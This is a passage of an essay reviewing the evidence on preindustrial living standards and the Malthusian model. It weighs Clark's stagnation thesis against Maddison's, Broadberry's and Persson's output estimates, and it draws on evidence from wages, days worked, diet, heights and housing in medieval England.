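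Quamrul Ashraf responded to Guinnane privately on one point, saying that he considers it better to assume equal population densities across a region's countries than to use the main alternative. That alternative divides the region's population in the proportions of 1950, which assumes that its countries grew at the same rate for centuries. Ashraf and Galor do not seem to have published a reply since 2023. Guinnane thinks the best check would be to repeat the analysis with the atlas's original regions, but this would mean recalculating every other variable for those regions, and nobody appears to have done it yet. Collins shares the worry about circular estimates but doesn't expect better population figures to change the results substantially.

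In their original article, Ashraf and Galor defended the atlas by citing a US Census Bureau comparison that found its totals close to those of other studies. Guinnane replies that the comparison covers only world totals, and that McEvedy and Jones had made their totals agree with earlier work. Ashraf and Galor also got similar results with Maddison's population figures. But Maddison took many of his early figures from the same atlas, changing only 23 percent of them for 1000 and 40 percent for 1500. His figures are therefore a partial check on the atlas for 1500 and a very weak one for earlier dates.

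Places with long farming histories were still very likely more densely populated, because farming supports many more people on a given area than hunting and gathering does. Egypt, for example, was clearly more crowded than Australia in 1500. The size of the effect is much less certain, as is any precise estimate of the difference technology made among societies that already farmed.

### The income figures

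The claim that productive countries were no richer than others depends on Maddison's income estimates. Clark agrees with the claim but rejects the estimates. Ashraf and Galor recognised that their test would be worthless if Maddison had filled gaps by assuming that preindustrial incomes were all about the same. They note that his figures vary between countries and change between 1000 and 1500. This rules out a uniform guess for the whole world, but Maddison could still have been cautious and given poorly documented countries similar incomes.

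Ashraf and Galor also gave less weight to countries that shared an identical income figure, since those figures were the most likely to be guesses. The estimated effect of farming history on income in 1500 rose only from 0.16 to 0.17. They then tried giving more weight to countries with large populations, which raised the estimate to 0.28, with a standard error of 0.17. They chose this second weighting as a hard test because it would exaggerate any tendency by Maddison to assume that advanced countries were richer. The effect is still not statistically significant, but the 95 percent confidence interval extends to about 0.6. Under both weightings, the effect for the year 1000 becomes significant at the looser 10 percent level but remains small.

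Reweighting the figures does not make any of them more accurate. More recent comparative work has used fewer countries with better records. The journal version of Deseau's study (abstract in Lewis 2024, in *Out of Subsistence*) covers nine European economies between the fourteenth and eighteenth centuries. It measures how quickly economies returned to their long-run income, so it does not show whether that income was higher in the more productive ones.

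## Clark's claim that living standards did not rise, and its critics

In a draft of *A Farewell to Alms*, Clark (2006) wrote that the average person in 1800 was no better off than the average person of 100,000 BC. He compared the food, clothing, heat, light, housing and furnishings available per head. He estimated that the English and Dutch of the eighteenth century lived about as well as people in the Neolithic, and that most people in China and Japan lived worse than cavemen.

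Clark did not mean that everyone was close to starving. He thinks people in Malawi or Tanzania are now poorer than the average preindustrial population was. Clark and McComb (2021) add in *Before the Dawn* that, if the thesis is right, a society's income did not depend on its level of technology.

### Foragers and paupers

Foragers left no wage records, so Clark compares their bodies and way of life with those of later people. He puts life expectancy at birth at 30 to 35 years for both the first foragers and people in 1800, and says that people were taller in the Neolithic than in 1800. He also says that foragers probably met their wants with little work, whereas the English of 1800 spent their lives in drudgery to get modest comforts.

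Skeletons give some support to the point about height. A blog post, Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, quotes Jared Diamond's figures for Greece and Turkey, where men averaged 5 feet 9 inches at the end of the ice ages and 5 feet 3 inches by 3000 BC, after people had taken up farming. Clark's data, which the post calls extremely scanty, suggest about 5 feet 4 inches for men in temperate Europe and Asia in the millennia that followed. Short adults usually had poor diets or frequent illness as children, and height alone can't show which. Early farmers lived close together, so infection may explain part of the loss.

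George Grantham reviewed the book from what he called a non-Malthusian perspective, yet he accepted much of this history. He wrote that after nine thousand years of farming, income per person was little higher than under hunting and gathering, and possibly lower. According to Clark's 2008 reply to reviewers, Grantham objected that the book treats the Industrial Revolution as the one great turning point when the Neolithic mattered as much.

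Voth (2008), in *Clark's intellectual Sudoku*, thought the comparison with foragers must be wrong. He cited the possessions of elderly paupers in eighteenth-century Essex, who left their goods to the parish in return for support. Of these households, 95 percent owned chairs, 46 percent items for making or serving tea, and 20 percent a clock or watch. Real wage figures largely omit the benefit of new goods. Clark's draft mentions tea, pepper and sugar, but his argument that a forager's diet and work were still more varied than an English labourer's doesn't answer the point about clocks.

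Voth also objected to leaving out the rich, since the same economy that fed the labourers paid for palaces, churches and concerts. Clark accepts that inequality could raise average income without helping the typical person. If landowners take a growing share, output per head can rise for centuries while wages stay flat. The claim that "the average person was no better off" can therefore be true of the typical person even if average income rose.

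The economist Brad DeLong, in *Tuesday Economic Growth Blogging* (2025), calls the case for flat consumption of necessities "rock solid" but declines to put a value on luxuries and culture. His main argument is that the world's population grew by only about 0.08 percent a year between 3000 BC and 1500, whereas a well-fed population would have grown by 1.4 percent a year or more. He concludes that most people were badly nourished. Slow growth is weaker evidence than he suggests, because disease can also hold down a well-fed population. England in 1400 was prosperous by Clark's account, yet its population was stable.

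### Maddison's figures

The best-known estimates of early incomes contradict Clark. Maddison estimated that income per person, in 1990 dollars, rose from $450 in the year 1 to $1,232 in 1820 in western Europe, and from $400 to $669 in Japan. In *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*, Clark says that Maddison guessed these figures by assuming that better technology must have made people richer. Persson (2008), in *The Malthus delusion*, replies that Clark is rejecting painstaking work because it does not fit his model.

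Persson is right that a model can't refute a measurement, but the $450 was hardly a measurement. The estimates he cites in support for the Roman Empire show how uncertain it is. He puts subsistence at about $400 a year. The most conservative estimate of Roman income is more than twice that, and one based on Raymond Goldsmith's work is about $1,700. For England in 1688, he cites about $1,400. These numbers suggest that incomes were well above the survival minimum, as Clark also believes. But they are weak support for an upward trend, since the estimate based on Goldsmith's work makes the Romans richer than the English of 1688. Persson himself thinks that income fell considerably after Rome collapsed and did not recover until the end of the Middle Ages.

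Persson's argument from towns is better. Townspeople don't grow their own food, so if their share of the population rises, each farmer must feed more people. He imagines an economy in which the urban share rises from 5 to 20 percent and the gap between urban and rural incomes widens, as he thinks happened in many parts of Europe after the eleventh century. Output per farm worker must then more than triple, or rise 2.2 times if the country imports a tenth of its food. The multiples depend on his assumptions, but a lasting rise in the urban share is hard to explain if farmers produced no more than before. It is less clear how much of the extra output reached the farmers.

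Like Persson, Robert Allen was sceptical. In *A Review of Gregory Clark's A Farewell to Alms*, he examined the evidence for six of the book's main claims, including the claim that living standards did not change, and judged all six questionable.

### Wages against output in England

England has enough records to estimate income in two ways, and the results conflict. *Clark's Malthus delusion*, by Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2018), defends the series they published in *British Economic Growth 1270–1870* (2015). That series adds up the output of farming, industry and services. They find that output per person grew by 0.17 percent a year from 1270 to 1700, doubling over that period, and by 0.48 percent a year from 1700 to 1870.

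Clark estimates incomes by multiplying daily wages by 300 working days a year, then adding rents and other returns on property. In about half the decades between 1200 and 1800, real day wages were higher than in 1800. Clark and McComb report that wages in Italy, Spain, Sweden, the Netherlands, the Ottoman Empire and Japan also had no upward trend before 1800. This evidence partly answers Guthmann's complaint in *The Malthusian Trap Never Existed* that the case for stagnation relies mainly on Clark's wage series for Britain, which Guthmann considers inaccurate and unrepresentative.

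Much of the dispute is about farming. Clark (2017), in *Growth or stagnation?*, argued that farm output can't have grown fourfold, though the Broadberry series implies it did. One of his tests was whether the harvest of 1300 would have provided enough work for the whole labour force. His own figures require at least 18 million acres of arable land in 1290, compared with Broadberry and colleagues' 12.75 million. That acreage looks impossible, since England had only 13.8 million acres of arable in 1871, and Broadberry and colleagues calculate that the extra ploughland would have needed another third of a million working animals and taken grazing from more than 10 million sheep.

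From 1300 to 1700, however, the two series for farm output grow at almost the same rate, 0.11 percent a year in Clark's and 0.13 percent in Broadberry and colleagues'. In the eighteenth century, Clark's grows by only 0.04 percent a year and theirs by 0.70 percent. England's population rose by about 70 percent in that century, so Clark's series implies that farm output per person fell by almost 40 percent. England imported little food until the nineteenth century, so food per person would have fallen by a similar amount. That is very unlikely, because by Clark and McComb's figures a farm labourer's real day wage rose by about a tenth between the early 1700s and the 1790s.

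### How many days did people work?

Output per person could rise while day wages stayed flat if people worked more days. In 2019, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimated the length of the working year using a method Clark had helped develop. They compared the pay of workers on annual contracts with that of workers hired by the day. If a year's contract paid as much as 100 days of casual work, they inferred that a day labourer worked about 100 days a year. They found that the working year grew from roughly 100 days in 1360 to nearly 350 by 1850. Broadberry and colleagues estimated that it was shortest after the Black Death, at 165 days. Humphries and Weisdorf's method assumes that the two kinds of work were equally attractive. If employers paid extra for labour at short notice, or workers accepted less in return for a secure job, the true number of days was higher.

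Whether farm labourers were richer in the fifteenth century than in the nineteenth depends on how many days a year they worked. In Clark and McComb's data, their real day wage was 53 percent higher in 1450–99 than in the 1830s. The following comparison of yearly earnings assumes that labourers in the 1830s worked 300 days a year.

| Days worked per year in 1450–99 | Real yearly earnings (1830s = 100) |
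|---|---|
| 100 | 51 |
| 165 | 84 |
| 200 | 102 |
| 250 | 127 |
| 300 | 153 |

The break-even point is about 196 days of work a year. One of Clark and McComb's reasons for thinking that people worked more than that comes from the value of workers' meals. Employers sometimes fed their workers and paid them less cash, so the difference in pay shows what the food cost. If a carpenter earned fourpence without food and twopence-halfpenny with it, his food was worth 38 percent of his full wage. A man who worked only 100 days a year would have had to feed himself for more than three and a half days on each day's pay, so he could have spent much less on each day's food. Clark and McComb calculate that a day's food should then have cost 15 to 20 percent of the day wage, but it averaged 41 percent between 1350 and 1602, almost the same as in 1834. This is good evidence against a 100-day year for people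 who lived on wages alone, but a labourer with a few acres could have fed himself from his own land on other days.

Clark and McComb also point to craftsmen at York Minster, who earned an average of 149 shillings in 1415, or about 297 days' pay at the usual rate. Cathedral work may have been unusually steady, but their evidence from farm accounts applies more widely. If labourers had worked only about 100 days a year, wages would have been 21 percent of farm output between 1270 and 1450, about half their nineteenth-century share. Another 27 percent of output would be unaccounted for after rent, tithes and the cost of capital. They conclude that people worked at least 200 to 250 days a year.

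A 100-day year seems too short, but 200 to 250 days is also well below the constant 300 that Clark used for his national income series. At 200 days, labourers in the late fifteenth century earned about as much in a year as those of the 1830s. That supports Clark for this pair of dates, but the fifteenth century was a high point. Day wages were at their lowest around 1300, so a comparison starting there allows for much more growth. If the growth came from longer hours, families had more to spend but less free time, and it is debatable whether they were better off.

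### Other evidence from medieval England

Clark has looked for evidence that doesn't depend on the length of the working year. Richer people spend a smaller share of their income on food, so a richer country needs a smaller share of its workers in farming, unless it trades a lot of food. From the poll tax returns of 1379–81, Clark (2013) calculated that only 56 to 59 percent of the English population worked in farming or fishing, which he thinks implies an income like that of 1800. An earlier version, *1381 and the Malthus Delusion*, gave 55 percent and an income close to that of 1817. Clark's reasoning is the same as Persson's about towns, but he reaches the opposite conclusion, and his measure also counts craftsmen and servants who lived in villages. But the poll taxes were collected a generation after the Black Death, when labour was scarce and wages had already risen, so the returns are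 of little use for estimating incomes in 1300.

The evidence on diet is mixed. Harris, Floud and Hong (2014) note that estimates of the calories available in Britain since the thirteenth century disagree about levels and trends. Clark and McComb count shopkeepers to infer what people ate. Exeter had nine butchers and fishmongers per thousand people in 1377, but only about four sellers of meat, fish and dairy products per thousand in 1850. The number of bakers per thousand also fell, from about 4.2 to 2.7, probably because shops had become larger, since people are unlikely to have been eating a third less bread. The ratio of meat sellers to bakers is therefore more useful, and it fell from 2.2 to 1.6.

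Bones provide more direct evidence. A heavy form of nitrogen builds up along the food chain, so people who eat a lot of meat, fish and dairy have more of it in their bones. On the usual scale, meat-eaters in rich countries today score about 10.5 and those in India, Pakistan and China about 9.0. Soldiers who died at the battle of Towton in 1461 scored 12.7, and almsmen at a Yorkshire hospital 12.3. Carbon readings suggest that sea fish does not explain these scores. Clark and McComb conclude that medieval people ate at least as much animal food as people in rich countries do now. But many of their medieval samples come from priories and other elite burial grounds. People from the one ordinary village in the sample, Wharram Percy in Yorkshire, scored 9.2, close to the figure for poorer countries today.

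Heights support Clark more clearly. In skeletons from dozens of English cemeteries, men averaged 170.6 centimetres between 900 and 1800, with no upward trend after 1100. Only two centuries differed significantly from the average. People who died in the 1300s were about 1.4 centimetres shorter and those who died in the 1400s about 1.9 centimetres taller, broadly in line with wages. Archaeologists can date most of the cemeteries only loosely, which would obscure short-term changes but should not hide a large rise over seven centuries.

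Clark and McComb also use a survey of 83 surviving timber houses, mostly built after 1350. They estimate that villagers had 12 to 14 square metres of floor space each, about double what they would expect at the income Broadberry and colleagues estimate. The houses that survive are likely to be the better ones, although some villages still have many of them, and the holdings attached were often small enough for one family to work. A bigger problem is that they compare the houses with homes in modern cities, where land is expensive. The houses are good evidence that many fifteenth-century peasants lived comfortably, but not of how their incomes compared with incomes in 1800.

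### Golden ages

Critics of the model cite golden ages in the Dutch Republic as well as Song China. The sociologist Jack Goldstone called such periods "efflorescences" in 2002. Jan Luiten van Zanden and Bas van Leeuwen estimate that Dutch output per person was 2.75 times as high in the 1790s as in 1347. Clark attributes high Dutch incomes partly to filthy, crowded cities, where high death rates kept the population down. He and McComb also note that Dutch real wages had no upward trend, so the output and wage evidence conflicts for the Dutch Republic as it does for England.

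Rafael Guthmann argued in 2023 that Western history had three cycles of rising and falling living standards, each lasting centuries, and that they disprove the Malthusian model. DeLong (2023) responded in *Yes* by simulating a Malthusian economy. He let technology improve by 5 percent a century and had population grow by 1 percent a year when living standards were 40 percent above subsistence. Then he added random shocks, such as plagues and good harvests. In his first run, income rose for 500 years, crashed, and then changed little for another 400.

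The population response in DeLong's simulation is about three times as strong as even the higher of Bouscasse and colleagues' two estimates for England, so upswings are possible without an unusually weak pull back to subsistence, but the size of the upswings depends on the shocks he chose. The simulation shows that chance could produce a golden age in a Malthusian economy, but not that it produced the prosperity of Greece or Rome, where DeLong himself thinks much more was involved. He also mentions that a taste for luxuries, late marriage, and the peace and trade of a large empire can raise incomes for a long time.

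Bouscasse and colleagues rely on steady productivity growth instead. If the Malthusian pull on wages is weak enough for productivity growth of 3 percent a decade to double the wage in the long run, the wage also rises slowly. It takes about 160 years to rise by 41 percent, which is half of the doubling in log terms. If productivity then stops growing, the wage takes about as long again to lose half of its gain. That looks very much like a golden age, but it requires faster productivity growth than the 2 percent a decade they estimate for England between 1600 and 1800.

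Persson had made a similar argument against Clark. In the 1980s, he and Peter Skott showed that continuous technical progress could keep income permanently above subsistence in a Malthusian economy. Persson used this to criticize the Malthusian hypothesis, whereas Bouscasse and colleagues use the same logic to defend it.

Their defence keeps the two links between population and income but drops Clark's stronger claim that income did not depend on technological progress. Clark put the typical rate of technological advance before 1800 at well below 1 percent a decade. With the same weak pull, even 1 percent a decade would eventually raise the wage by only about a quarter, which would be hard to detect in the surviving records.
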